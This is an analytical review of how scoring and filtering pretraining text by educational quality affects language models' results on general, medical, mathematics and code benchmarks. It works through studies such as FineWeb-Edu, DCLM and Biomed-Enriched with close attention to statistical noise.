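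This PDF corpus contains many government, legal and scientific documents, and many horse-racing records. Hugging Face still chose the grade-school rubric for its educational subset because it gave better test results. Instead of setting a fixed threshold, though, it kept the top 10% of documents in each language. The scoring method also favours long files, because the team scored both the beginning and the end of any document over 10,000 characters and used the higher score.

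### How a threshold sets the mixture

Suppose a corpus has 900,000 travel pages and 100,000 science pages, all of the same length. Suppose also that 4% of the travel pages and 40% of the science pages score at least 3, and that 0.2% of the travel pages and 8% of the science pages score at least 4.

| | Travel pages | Science pages | Science's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 900,000 | 100,000 | 10% |
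| Threshold of 3 | 36,000 | 40,000 | 53% |
| Threshold of 4 | 1,800 | 8,000 | 82% |

Nobody decided that more than half of the corpus should be science, but a threshold of 3 has that effect. In general:

new share = old share × (subject's retention rate / overall retention rate)

Here the filter keeps 40% of the science and 7.6% of the whole corpus, so science's share grows by a factor of 5.3. The 76,000 remaining pages include 40,000 pages of science, while 76,000 pages picked at random would include about 7,600. A model trained on the filtered pages would probably do better on a science test than one trained on the random pages, even if the scores couldn't distinguish good science pages from bad ones.

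The same thing can happen within medicine. If a corpus were half biomedical and half clinical, and a developer kept only the paragraphs that scored 4 in Biomed-Enriched, the result would be 63% biomedical and 37% clinical.

Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) studied this hidden change in real web text in *Organize the Web*. They sorted a 200-billion-token corpus into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials, academic writing and product pages. They then trained 512 very small models on different mixtures of topics to estimate which mixture would best suit a given test, and did the same for formats.

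The best mixture for MMLU had far more science and technology, followed by history and health, and more academic writing and question-and-answer forums. FineWeb-Edu's filter tends to keep similar text, although its rubric doesn't mention any of these subjects. The best mixture for HellaSwag had more text about home and hobbies and about fashion and beauty, and many more tutorials. No single mixture suits both tests, so a developer who picks a threshold by its test results also chooses a mixture that suits those tests.

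Wettig and colleagues then measured how much of the benefit of filtering comes from the mix of topics and formats alone. Models trained on text with the same mix as the filtered corpus kept up to 84% of the gain from FineWeb-Edu's filter. This is the best case, from models with one billion parameters, but it suggests that much of the filter's benefit comes from choosing subjects and formats rather than from choosing the best pages within them. For the DCLM filter, a reference-set classifier, matching the mix alone did considerably worse than using the filter itself, so that filter probably detects something finer than topic and format.

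### Why clinical text scores lower

Clinical paragraphs might score lower because they have less to teach, or because the rubric describes a textbook and a case report isn't one. Two invented passages about the same danger illustrate the difference:

> Ramipril lowers the hormone aldosterone, and spironolactone blocks its action. Aldosterone makes the kidneys excrete potassium, so taking both drugs can raise the potassium in the blood to a dangerous level.

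> A 71-year-old woman taking ramipril and spironolactone arrived with muscle weakness. Her potassium was 7.1 mmol/L, and her ECG showed tall, peaked T waves. We gave intravenous calcium gluconate, then insulin with glucose, and stopped the ramipril and spironolactone.

The first passage introduces a concept from the curriculum, as the third point of the Biomed-Enriched rubric requires. The second never states the concept, so a strict rater could give it only 2. But it contains a symptom, a dangerous potassium level, a warning sign on the ECG and an order of treatment, none of which is in the first. A doctor needs to know both, and candidates in medical examinations often have to read a description of a patient and say what to do next.

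Some of the low scores are surely deserved, because Llama rated each paragraph without the rest of the article, and many paragraphs in a case report contain little more than a note that the patient went home on day nine and felt well. The rubric doesn't exclude case reports, since 57% of their paragraphs got a 4.

However, text with a high concentration of medical terms can still get a low educational score. Huang and colleagues measured the share of each document's characters in medical terms. Of the corpora they compared, NACHOS, an existing French medical corpus, had the highest average share (37%) but the lowest mean educational score (1.32). A corpus of PubMed text translated into French averaged 20% and 4.10. The main reason is probably that half of the documents in NACHOS are no more than 11 words long, which is too short to earn points for structure or explanation, however many medical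 terms they contain.

The gap between biomedical and clinical text is therefore poor evidence that clinical text is worth less in training. When Touchent and colleagues repeated mostly clinical articles ten times in training, results improved on a test of professional medicine but fell on several other medical tests. A rubric can also reward cases, as Huang and colleagues' does by giving its fifth point to case narratives that draw out a general pattern. Scores from a textbook-style rubric are safer for comparing case reports with each other than for comparing them with reviews.

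## Does filtering general web text by score improve knowledge tests?

Models trained on high-scoring web text do clearly better on grade-school science questions than models trained on ordinary web text. The gain is smaller on MMLU, which includes university and professional subjects, and some experiments show no gain there.

### The matched-token experiment

To test FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues trained models that differed only in their training text. All had 1.71 billion parameters and were trained on the same number of tokens. The researchers generally trained two models on each version of the data, with different random samples of text and different starting parameters, and averaged their scores. They compared filters in runs of about 28 billion tokens and confirmed the main results in runs of 350 billion.

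The token counts have to match because a model trained on more tokens usually scores higher. But this comparison shows only which text raises scores more per token when there is plenty of both. FineWeb-Edu has 1.3 trillion tokens, so a run of 350 billion doesn't need to repeat any pages. A run of ten trillion would, and the German study *Repetition over Diversity* examines the trade-off between repeating text and using more varied text.

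Two models trained on the same corpus get different scores because their starting parameters and the order of the text are random. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured this in *DataDecide* by training models three times on each of 25 corpora, including FineWeb-Edu. For models with one billion parameters, the standard deviation between runs (roughly their typical distance from the average) was as high as 2 points on most tests for some corpora. If scores vary that much for both corpora in a comparison, the gap between single runs has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points (2 × √2), so a lead of two or three points on one test could easily be luck.

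Averages over many tests vary less between training runs than scores on single tests. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports three runs of a 1.34-billion-parameter model trained on text that a different kind of filter picked from FineWeb-Edu. The standard deviation across the runs was 1.9 points on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, but under 0.4 on the mean of eleven tests.

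### FineWeb-Edu's gain

In the 2024 experiment, after training on 350 billion tokens, the model trained on FineWeb scored 33% on MMLU and the one trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37%. On ARC, the scores were 46% and 57%. Rules had already removed much of the junk from FineWeb, so these differences show the gain from the educational filter beyond ordinary cleaning.

A score of 33% on MMLU does not mean that the model knows a third of the answers. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. Suppose that a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest:

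score = k + (1 − k) / 4

A score of 33% then means that k is about 11%, and a score of 37% means that it is about 16%. This is only a rough guide, because real models have partial knowledge of many answers, but it shows that such small models can answer few MMLU questions without guessing. Penedo and colleagues describe the gain as a relative improvement of about 12%, but it is about 50% when measured from the level of guessing. On ARC, where nearly all questions also have four options, k rises from 28% to 43%.

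After only 38 billion tokens, the FineWeb-Edu model scored 33.6% on MMLU, slightly more than the FineWeb model reached after 350 billion. A model trained on the next best dataset for this test, the English web portion of the Matrix corpus, needed about 300 billion tokens to reach the same level. This eightfold reduction in tokens and the four-point gain in score are largely the same result, because models of this size improve so slowly on MMLU that a gap of a few points corresponds to hundreds of billions of tokens.

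The eleven-point gain on ARC is far larger than chance differences between runs would produce. The four-point gain on MMLU is probably real too, because MMLU was one of the less noisy tests when Magnusson and colleagues compared runs of a 150-million-parameter model. Both figures may slightly overstate the benefit, since Penedo and colleagues chose the threshold of 3 based on its average score on much the same tests. But they had only a few whole-number thresholds to choose from, so this can't account for much of the gain.

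### What the filtered model predicts worse

The threshold of 3 was a compromise to limit losses on tests like HellaSwag, and the filter also makes models worse at predicting everyday text. Penedo and colleagues measured this using perplexity (lower is better) on Paloma, a collection of text from many sources. A model with a perplexity of 15 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens.

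| Text | FineWeb model | FineWeb-Edu model |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers | 32.3 | 23.4 |
| Other academic papers | 12.2 | 10.2 |
| Code from GitHub | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| Wikipedia | 12.0 | 12.2 |
| Books | 22.1 | 24.0 |
| Common Crawl pages | 14.5 | 18.3 |
| Reddit | 23.8 | 29.9 |
| Tweets in African American English | 246.9 | 575.1 |

Results were worst on the tweets. Perplexity more than doubled on those in African American English and nearly doubled, from 98.5 to 192.4, on a comparison set labelled "white".

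Penedo and colleagues say that FineWeb-Edu favours Wikipedia, but the detailed results are mixed. Paloma contains several copies of Wikipedia, and the filtered and unfiltered models perform almost equally on two of them. On a third, which is divided by subject, filtering lowers perplexity from 12.7 to 10.2 on biology and from 12.7 to 9.9 on one set of mathematics pages, but raises it from 14.4 to 18.1 on mass media and from 11.3 to 14.7 on sport. All these pages share Wikipedia's encyclopaedic style, so the difference comes mostly from the subject. A model trained on less text about television and football predicts articles about them less well.

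These figures reflect the contents of each corpus more than the skill of each model. Penedo and colleagues kept training pages that also appear in Paloma because they wanted to see which kinds of text each corpus contained. Some of the FineWeb-Edu model's advantage on papers may therefore come from training on the same papers.

### Later comparisons with ordinary web text

The most informative later test is Google's *TBDFILTERING* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2026), which reused the FineWeb-Edu prompt but did not use a scorer. The researchers sorted documents by their embeddings into a tree of clusters, from broad to narrow. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated about 100 passages sampled from a cluster. They kept the whole cluster if the average rating was 1 or more and discarded it if the average was 0.5 or less. They split clusters in between into smaller ones, which they sampled in turn.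 Gemini had to rate fewer than 10% of the passages.

They also tried a general prompt, which rewards clear language, information and reliability and counts children's stories and good product descriptions as useful. As a further comparison they ran FineWeb-Edu's own scorer. In each case they trained Gemma 3 models of three sizes on 172 billion tokens, and compared them with models trained on random text from the same corpus. These are the results on FineWeb, in per cent:

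| Test and model size | Random text | FineWeb-Edu scorer | Clusters, educational prompt | Clusters, general prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, 270M | 25.0 | 29.6 | 30.3 | 27.6 |
| ARC, 1B | 30.9 | 39.9 | 40.4 | 38.1 |
| ARC, 4B | 37.9 | 48.5 | 47.3 | 45.5 |
| MMLU, 270M | 26.0 | 25.1 | 25.7 | 26.4 |
| MMLU, 1B | 25.4 | 24.5 | 27.5 | 25.2 |
| MMLU, 4B | 25.4 | 26.0 | 27.9 | 25.7 |
| HellaSwag, 270M | 40.1 | 40.3 | 42.2 | 43.4 |
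| HellaSwag, 1B | 58.5 | 57.8 | 60.3 | 62.5 |
| HellaSwag, 4B | 71.1 | 68.6 | 70.7 | 72.5 |

Filtering with FineWeb-Edu's scorer raises ARC scores by about 9 points at one billion parameters and 11 at four billion, close to what Penedo and colleagues found with a different model design. Each result appears to come from a single training run. Busa-Fekete and colleagues averaged the last ten saved versions from each run, which smooths out fluctuations within a run but not differences between runs. Even so, ARC scores rise in all nine comparisons with random text, which is unlikely to be luck.

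The general prompt, which asked for clear and informative text, gave between half and four-fifths of the educational prompt's ARC gain with the same clusters, and it raised HellaSwag at every size. A good part of the improvement on school science therefore doesn't depend on asking for educational text, and the general prompt does less harm to everyday knowledge.

The MMLU results are weak evidence about filtering either way, because a test can't show the benefit of better training text if every model scores close to guessing. Even the largest model, trained on random text, scored 25.4%, which is what guessing would give, though the smaller models of Penedo and colleagues reached 33%. The tests may differ, because Busa-Fekete and colleagues cite a version of MMLU rewritten to exclude questions that models have already seen. The answer format may also matter. Small models often fail to name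 the right letter when offered options A to D, even if they give the right answer's wording the highest probability. Magnusson and colleagues therefore used the wording, which suits models of up to a billion parameters.

The gain also depends on the starting corpus. Busa-Fekete and colleagues repeated the experiment on The Pile, which combines web pages with curated sources, and found that FineWeb-Edu's scorer changed ARC scores by −0.4, +1.7 and −0.4 points at the three sizes. Selecting 172 billion tokens keeps about half of The Pile's 334 billion but only about 4% of FineWeb, so the filter is much less selective on The Pile. The Pile also probably had less low-quality text to begin with. A third corpus, C4, has only 173 billion tokens, so the same selection keeps nearly all of it, and the differences there are hard to attribute to filtering.

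In Arabic the effect is small. AlOtaibi and colleagues trained a model with 1.23 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens of Arabic web text and averaged its results over ten tests. Text cleaned only by rules and deduplication gave 34.03%. Filtering with a reference-set classifier gave 34.29%, and filtering with their educational scorer, at a threshold of 2 rather than 3, gave 34.70%. They later trained three models on different samples of the educationally filtered text and got a mean of 34.65% with a standard deviation of 0.35. They ran the baseline without either filter only once. If its results vary as much, the gain of about 0.6 points is roughly 1.5 times its standard error, which is encouraging but not conclusive.

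The individual Arabic tests are noisier still. With the educational filter, the score on a set of school exams rose from 28.1% to 30.8%. But a model trained on uncleaned text in the same series of experiments scored 31.6%, so the 2.7-point gain may be noise. On an Arabic counterpart of MMLU, the gain was half a point.

Two other results point weakly in the same direction, though the differences are small enough that they could be noise. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compares one-billion-parameter models after supervised fine-tuning, a second stage of training on worked examples of tasks. Models pretrained with FineWeb-Edu scored 55.1% on science tests, against 54.3% for those pretrained with RefinedWeb, a web corpus cleaned by rules. On common-sense tests, the FineWeb-Edu models scored 50.8%, against 51.2% for the RefinedWeb models.

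The other, the Portuguese experiment in *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs*, is not a matched test. Only about a tenth of the Portuguese pages scored high for education or science, too few to train on alone, so the researchers added them to 80 billion tokens of other web text. They then further trained an existing English model, a process called continual pretraining, on the text with and without the added pages. The model with the added pages was ahead until 60 billion tokens, behind until 150 billion, and ahead again at the end by up to 1.5 points, on a scale where guessing scores zero. It also had about 20 billion more tokens of distinct text to learn from, so any benefit could come from the extra variety rather than from the scores.

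### Comparisons with other filters

A developer in practice chooses between filters, not between a filter and nothing. Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues (2025), in *SmolLM2*, trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 350 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, from DCLM, whose filter is a reference-set classifier, and from mixtures of the two:

| Test | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM | 60% FineWeb-Edu, 40% DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
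| MMLU | 37.5 | 35.5 | 37.0 |
| ARC | 57.5 | 53.5 | 56.0 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 41.9 | 40.8 | 41.9 |
| HellaSwag | 60.1 | 62.3 | 62.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 36.2 | 40.1 | 38.5 |
| PIQA (practical physical knowledge) | 76.2 | 76.9 | 76.4 |

FineWeb-Edu scores higher on the three school-like tests and DCLM on the other three. Their averages over all six are nearly tied, at 51.6% and 51.5%, so whether the educational filter is better depends on which tests a developer includes. Ben Allal and colleagues chose the 60/40 mixture because it averages 52.0% and scores close to the better corpus on both groups of tests.

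The scores for each corpus come from a single trained model, and one odd result suggests how noisy they are. A mixture with the proportions reversed, 40% FineWeb-Edu and 60% DCLM, scored 39.0% on OpenBookQA, lower than either corpus alone. Mixing two good corpora is unlikely to make a model worse at elementary science than training on just one of them. Differences of one or two points in this table are therefore weak evidence, but the four-point differences on ARC and CommonsenseQA are harder to dismiss.

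Garrod and colleagues tested whether further selection helps after educational filtering, using FineWeb-Edu as their baseline. They selected from a deduplicated version of FineWeb-Edu, keeping the 16% of documents that scored above the median for factual accuracy, for holding a learner's interest and for pedagogical structure. They trained one-billion-parameter models on 45 billion tokens, of which 70% was web text and the rest was the same mathematics and code in every run.

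Mean accuracy over nine tests rose from 38.1% with FineWeb-Edu to 39.0% with the new selection. Scores rose most on ARC and HellaSwag, by roughly three to five points across versions of the selection. The gains on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, were close to zero. HellaSwag's improvement is a little surprising, since educational filtering usually lowers scores on that test. Perhaps the criterion for holding a learner's interest, which favors relatable examples, brought back some of the everyday material that FineWeb-Edu's rubric filters out.

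By mistake, Garrod and colleagues also trained a model on a selection with a stricter cutoff for pedagogical structure and looser ones for accuracy and interest. It scored 39.6%, better than the selection they had planned. So did a model that got half of its web text from this accidental selection and half from DCLM. The accidental selection beat the planned one by more than half the margin by which the planned one beat FineWeb-Edu. With only one run each, there is no way to tell whether the exact cutoffs matter a great deal or luck contributed to both differences. Their published error bars don't settle this, because they reflect only which questions are in the tests.

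### ARC and MMLU side by side

The comparisons differ in what they measure the filter against, and most have only one run on each side:

| Study | Compared with | Runs per side | Change on ARC | Change on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penedo and colleagues | FineWeb | 2 in their general procedure | +11 | +4 |
| Busa-Fekete and colleagues, FineWeb-Edu scorer | Random FineWeb text | 1 | +5 to +11 | −1 to +1 |
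| AlOtaibi and colleagues (Arabic versions) | Text cleaned by rules | 1 | +1.4 | +0.5 |
| Ben Allal and colleagues | DCLM | 1 | +4 | +2 |
| Garrod and colleagues | FineWeb-Edu | 1 | About +3 to +5 | About 0 |

For English web text, the gain on ARC is well established. Two organisations found it with different models. The gain is largest compared with ordinary web text and shrinks to about four points compared with text selected by another good filter.

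The evidence that filtering improves MMLU scores is weaker. The only clear gains come from Hugging Face, which ran both the 2024 experiment and the comparison with DCLM on nearly identical models. Google's test couldn't have reliably detected a gain of that size, and Garrod and colleagues measured only what a second filter adds to the first. The four-point gain therefore hasn't been independently confirmed, but these other tests don't clearly refute it.

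## Does it improve knowledge of a specialist field such as medicine?

There is no clear evidence that filtering by educational score improves a model's knowledge of medicine. In the most direct experiment, a model trained on a large archive of medical papers without the low-scoring paragraphs did no better on average than one trained on the whole archive, though the experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Filtering has helped more in mathematics and program code, where developers wrote rubrics for the subject and could usually discard most of the original text.

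### Filtering medical papers

Touchent and colleagues tested their scores by continual pretraining. They started from OLMo2-7B-stage1, an open seven-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, saved after its first stage of training. They prepared several versions of the PubMed Central archive and trained a separate copy of the model on 33.6 billion tokens from each, with identical settings.

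One version, BE-Educational, keeps every article but removes the paragraphs that score below 3. The remaining paragraphs stay in their original order, so the model trains on articles with gaps in them. The baseline, BE-Base, is the unfiltered archive. The two versions differ only in the filter, so a difference in results can't come from extra clinical text or a deliberate change of subject.

The models took nine tests. MedMCQA comes from Indian medical entrance exams, and many of its questions are a single line asking for a fact. MedQA comes from the United States medical licensing exam, and a typical question describes a patient and asks for the diagnosis or the next step. PubMedQA pairs the abstract of a paper with a research question to be answered yes, no or maybe, so it tests reading as much as memory. The other six are subjects from MMLU.

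| Test | Questions | Unfiltered | Filtered | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 4,183 | 41.91% | 43.08% | +49 |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 44.85% | 45.64% | +10 |
| PubMedQA | 500 | 76.40% | 77.00% | +3 |
| Clinical Knowledge | 265 | 64.15% | 65.28% | +3 |
| Medical Genetics | 100 | 69.00% | 71.00% | +2 |
| Anatomy | 135 | 57.04% | 57.04% | 0 |
| Professional Medicine | 272 | 59.93% | 58.82% | −3 |
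| College Biology | 144 | 70.83% | 68.06% | −4 |
| College Medicine | 173 | 59.54% | 56.65% | −5 |
| Mean of the nine tests | | 60.41% | 60.29% | |

The question counts are the standard sizes of these tests, and every percentage matches a whole number of questions at that size. The two-point gain on Medical Genetics that Touchent and colleagues cite as a benefit of filtering amounts to two questions, and the loss of nearly three points on College Medicine amounts to five.

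MedMCQA is the only one of the nine tests large enough to say much by itself. If two models score p₁ and p₂ on n questions, and their answers are independent, the standard error of the gap is:

SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

For MedMCQA this comes to 1.08 points, and the gain is 1.17 points. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large between two equally good models more than a quarter of the time.

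The formula probably overstates the standard error, because both models answered the same questions and were trained from the same starting model, so they must have got many of the same answers right. The standard error is then close to √(d/n), where d is the share of questions that exactly one of the models answered correctly. If d were 15%, the standard error would be 0.6 points and the gain would look fairly convincing, but d can't be worked out from the published totals. Neither formula accounts for random variation between training runs, and each version of the archive had only one run.

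The mean of the nine tests is even less informative. The difference between the models' means is −0.12 points, with a standard error of about 1.5, so the filter could plausibly help or hurt by two points. This mean also gives one Medical Genetics question as much weight as 42 MedMCQA questions. If all 7,045 questions count equally, the filtered model answers 55 more correctly, a gain of 0.8 points, which is again about one standard error. The two ways of averaging give effects with opposite signs, and neither effect is distinguishable from zero.

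The experiment could easily have missed the benefit of a useful filter. Training on the unfiltered archive raised the mean only from 59.09% to 60.41%, and the paragraphs scoring below 3 can't make up much more than a quarter of the archive. Suppose that they supplied a quarter of the baseline's tokens and taught the model nothing, and that the gain is proportional to the amount of useful text. Replacing them with useful ones would multiply the 1.32-point gain by 4/3, to 1.76 points. The filter would then add 0.44 points, less than a third of the standard error.

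The tests themselves had room for improvement. Llama-3-8B, a general model of about the same size, averages 69.9% on them.

### The claim about a third of the tokens

According to the abstract of the same paper, a combination of techniques matched the baseline with a third of the training tokens. That result comes from BE-All, another version of the archive. BE-All uses the same filter, but it also repeats clinical articles, articles with case reports and articles containing French, and it puts the predicted labels in front of each paragraph. The experiment didn't include a version with all the other changes and no filter, so it doesn't show how much the filter contributed.

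The filter alone averaged 60.29%, the labels 60.07%, the repeated case-report articles 59.81% and the repeated clinical articles 58.70%, all below the baseline's 60.41%. The French version had its own French test. Combined, the components averaged 61.08%, 0.67 points above the baseline. They may work better together, but the difference is less than half a standard error.

One result hints that the filter may matter more in combination with the other methods. Repeating clinical articles lowered the model's MedMCQA score by 2.6 points, or 2.4 standard errors, the clearest difference from the baseline in these results. BE-All also repeats clinical articles, yet it scored 42.79% on that test, above the baseline. Case reports contain many sentences that aren't worth repeating ten times, and the filter may have removed the worst of them. The labels might equally have prevented the loss, and no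 run separates the two explanations.

The ratio of one third is also a very unstable measure of the saving in tokens, even if BE-All does learn somewhat faster. The baseline's mean rose by only 1.32 points over its whole run, so a slight lead at any stage amounts to a large saving in tokens. The choice of questions alone gives a single model's mean a standard error of about 1.1 points.

### Choosing among medical web pages

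A filter's value is hard to show on PubMed Central because little of the text scores low. Huang and colleagues instead used French web pages about health, whose scores vary much more. They rewrote the FineWeb-Edu rubric for medical students, trainee doctors and practising clinicians.

Huang and colleagues trained their scorer in two rounds, first on a million pages rated by a smaller Qwen model and then on 90,000 rated by a much larger one. Unlike FineWeb-Edu's scorer, it had all its layers updated during training, and it could process up to 8,192 tokens at a time. On 10,000 held-out pages, its weighted F1 against the large model's exact scores was 0.66. It found 57% of the pages rated 5, whereas FineWeb-Edu's scorer found about 1%. Part of the improvement comes from having many more examples to learn from, since pages rated 5 were about twenty times as common here. Huang and colleagues spot-checked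 the ratings by hand but report no systematic comparison with clinicians.

They trained encoders, which learn by filling in hidden words using the words on both sides. Unlike the models discussed so far, encoders don't write text. Developers adapt them to tasks such as finding drug names in a doctor's letter. For each version of the corpus, they trained an encoder with 135 million parameters on 20 billion tokens. Five of the seven test tasks involve marking terms or other expressions in medical text, and the other two involve sorting texts into medical categories.

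The study sums up the seven tasks in two ways. The normalised score sets the worst version on each task to 0 and the best to 100, then averages. The win rate is the share of task-by-task comparisons that a version wins against the others. The table adds a plain average of the task results, which are F1 scores:

| Training text | Normalised score | Win rate | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All health pages | 45.0 | 45.5 | 64.6 |
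| Educational score of at least 2 | 47.5 | 31.2 | 65.5 |
| Educational score of at least 4 | 59.2 | 40.3 | 65.9 |
| Biomedical and clinical subjects only | 63.6 | 50.7 | 65.9 |
| Those subjects, educational score of at least 4 | 62.6 | 46.8 | 66.1 |
| Medical terms make up at least 10% of the text | 78.3 | 66.2 | 66.5 |
| At least 10% medical terms, educational score of at least 4 | 81.3 | 68.8 | 66.7 |

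The training data in the first row is already limited to health pages, so the later rows show the effect of further selection. When pages are selected further by educational score alone, the two summary measures conflict. A threshold of 4 raises the normalised score by 14 points but lowers the win rate by 5.

The results on individual tasks explain why. With that filter, scores fall on four tasks and rise on three. The whole average gain comes from DIAMED, which asks for the diagnostic category of a clinical case. F1 on that task rises from 56.7 to 65.6, while the average change over the other six is almost exactly zero. This large gain raises the overall average but counts as only one win. Encoders trained on every other version of the text scored at least 63.5 on DIAMED, as did those trained on two older French medical corpora. The unfiltered pages may contain something that hurts this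 task, or the encoder trained on them may have had an unlucky run. Huang and colleagues repeated the final adaptation to each task five times, but this can't show whether the pretraining was unlucky.

Adding the educational score to either the subject filter or the medical-term filter raises F1 by about 0.2 points. This only weakly supports the paper's conclusion that educational quality and medical terms complement each other. However, the educational score was at a disadvantage, because adding it left so little text that the encoder must have read it about fifteen times with the medical-term filter and more than twenty times with the subject filter, compared with about twice for the full set.

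The success of the medical-term filter has a lot to do with how encoders learn. They learn by filling in hidden words, which teaches them something about medicine when the word is a drug name but not when it is "the". Most of the tasks also reward familiarity with terminology, and none is an exam. The results are therefore useful to someone building software to read medical records, but they are weak evidence about whether filtering teaches a text-writing model more medicine.

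*Essential-Web v1.0* reports an experiment that does use exam questions, though its filter is a reference-set classifier, the DCLM filter, instead of an educational score. Essential AI trained a 2.3-billion-parameter model on 320 billion tokens of general web text, then on 80 billion tokens of medical pages chosen by their labels for subject, reasoning and technical correctness. A second model got only those medical pages that also passed the DCLM filter.

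The DCLM filter raised scores on MMLU's medical subjects from 29.5% to 39.2%, and on CareQA, a set of questions from Spanish exams for health professionals, from 27.7% to 31.5%. Both gains exceed four standard errors. Scores rose by two points on MedQA and by only 0.2 on MedMCQA, and both of these gains could be due to chance. A quality filter can therefore make a large difference even among pages already selected for medical content. Some of the improvement may be in answering questions rather than in medical knowledge, because the DCLM filter tends to select text that resembles instructions with answers, and the model trained without it scored only a few points above guessing.

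### Mathematics and code

Filtering produced a much larger effect in mathematics. Ben Allal and colleagues found that existing collections of mathematical web pages contained too many academic papers on advanced ideas and too little step-by-step reasoning. For a new collection, FineMath, they therefore had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct rate pages using a rubric that gives higher scores to worked reasoning at middle-school and high-school level.

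SmolLM2's developers tested FineMath by continuing to train a partly trained version of the model on a mixture that was 60% mathematics. Using FineMath's pages with scores of 4 or 5 doubled the model's result on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, compared with using an older corpus called InfiMM-WebMath. On MATH, which has harder competition problems, the result was six times as high. But the two corpora contain different pages, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the scorer.

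A second comparison better isolates the scorer's effect. Ben Allal and colleagues ran the scorer on InfiMM-WebMath itself and kept the 8.5 billion tokens that scored 4 or 5, about a fifth of the corpus. Training on this fifth gave better results than training on the whole corpus. The benefit levelled off after about 80 billion tokens of training, or roughly ten passes through the selected pages.

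*Essential-Web v1.0* cautions that FineMath's rubric directly targets the level of GSM8K and MATH. In Essential AI's runs, a model trained on FineMath scored 26.4% on GSM8K, against 14.6% for one trained on OpenWebMath, another mathematical corpus. On MMLU's mathematics subjects, some of which are at college level, the scores were 32.3% and 29.9%, a gap of little more than one standard error. Filtering for school mathematics clearly improved performance at that level, but the evidence that it improved more advanced mathematics is weak.

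The FineMath scorer may not be essential even there, because several sensible ways of finding worked mathematics seem to do about equally well. Essential AI selected one set of mathematical pages using only its labels for reasoning and correctness, and another by ranking all pages about mathematics with the FineMath scorer. Models trained on the two sets scored 21.3% and 22.4% respectively on GSM8K, a difference well within chance, while a model trained on general DCLM text scored 4.8%.

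A biased scorer can still do worse than a simpler one. *InfiMM-WebMath-40B* (2024) tested two filters that selected for mathematical content rather than teaching value. Text chosen by a language-model scorer gave 17.5% on GSM8K, compared with 20.2% for text chosen by fastText. The paper attributes the gap to the language model's bias towards long documents, which are a poor match for a test of short word problems.

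For program code, Ben Allal and colleagues made a direct comparison between filtered and unfiltered text. They trained a separate educational scorer for each of 15 programming languages on ratings from Llama-3-70B, and generally kept files with a score of at least 3. For Java they used a threshold of 2, which worked better. The results for the four largest languages are the percentages of programming problems solved:

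| Language | Tokens kept | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 43% | 20.7% | 25.6% |
| C++ | 23% | 16.7% | 24.8% |
| JavaScript | 25% | 18.2% | 22.4% |
| Java | 92% | 17.6% | 22.7% |

Each test is small, and the Python gain is eight problems out of 164, but a rise in all four languages is more persuasive than a rise in any one. Removing 8% of the Java tokens seems to have helped as much as removing over half of the Python tokens. However, each model trained on all 15 languages together, so the Java result may have benefited from better Python and C++ data. The gains show that the filter improves a coding model, but not how much each language's own filter contributed.

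### Science and finance

Tests in the sciences are less conclusive. In *SciLitLLM*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) scored textbooks and research papers with FineWeb-Edu's rubric, still aimed at grade school. The mismatch probably did little harm, because they discarded only the lowest-scoring quarter, and much of what they wanted to remove was reference lists and text garbled in the conversion from PDF. A grade-school rubric can detect garbled text as well as any other.

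They continued training Qwen2.5-7B on the remaining text, mixed with general web text, and compared three cutoffs by the average of four science tests. Dropping the lowest 15% gave 58.32%, dropping 25% gave 58.75%, and dropping 35% gave 57.67%. They read this as a trade-off in which a loose filter leaves in poor text and a strict one removes too much knowledge. That's plausible, but a spread of 1.1 points between single runs is weak evidence for it. All three models beat the original Qwen model's 56.15%, so the extra training helped, but without a run on unfiltered text we can't tell whether the filtering contributed.

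General educational filtering did not help with science in Essential AI's experiments, reported in *Essential-Web v1.0*. When the 2.3-billion-parameter model trained on FineWeb-Edu for its last 80 billion tokens, it scored 26.7% on MMLU's science and engineering subjects, compared with 27.7% for DCLM. Selecting science and engineering pages first and then applying the DCLM filter gave 34.5%. The first two scores are too close to the 25% expected from guessing to show much about which corpus is better, but the third suggests that choosing the right subjects matters a great deal.

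Developers of financial models use similar filters. The *QianfanHuijin Technical Report* (2025) describes a Chinese financial model whose developers kept only text above a strict threshold for writing quality and density of knowledge. They also used a classifier to find financial pages, cleaned the text with rules and added private data from business partners. Good results from the model could come from any of these steps.

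### Why the medical gains look small

The simplest explanation is that the filter had little to remove. The mathematics scorer removed four-fifths of InfiMM-WebMath, whereas the medical filter kept at least roughly three-quarters of PubMed Central. Google's researchers found that FineWeb-Edu's scorer barely changed ARC results on The Pile, a corpus that already included curated sources. The French health pages fit this explanation less well. Their quality varied widely and the threshold of 4 removed over three-quarters of the words, yet six of the seven tasks showed no average gain. But those tasks don't measure exam knowledge, so they are weak evidence against the explanation.

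The level of the rubric probably matters as well. In mathematics, the gains were largest on tests at the level the rubric described. The textbook-style rubric for PubMed Central may be a poor match for MedQA's questions about patients. A fair test would apply a textbook rubric and a clinical one to the same medical corpus and train a model on each selection. The French study can't isolate the effect of the rubric, because it also changed the corpus and the kind of model.

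Selecting among research papers may also have limited benefit. *Data Darwinism Part I* (2026) reports that scientific books and papers filtered only with rules and a small model gave almost no improvement over a baseline, even on a test designed to match the text. Having a language model remove clutter and repair damaged passages brought a gain of 0.38 points. The paper argues that experts leave out too many steps for a model to learn well from their writing, which it calls a "learnability gap".

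*daVinci-LLM* (2026) describes a pipeline built on the same idea. It discards scientific documents with no educational value, then uses large models to clean the remaining papers and rewrite them to add missing explanations. If those explanations are what matters, filtering alone isn't enough, because a filter can only select existing text. This might explain why filtering works better for school mathematics, where the web already has many worked solutions.

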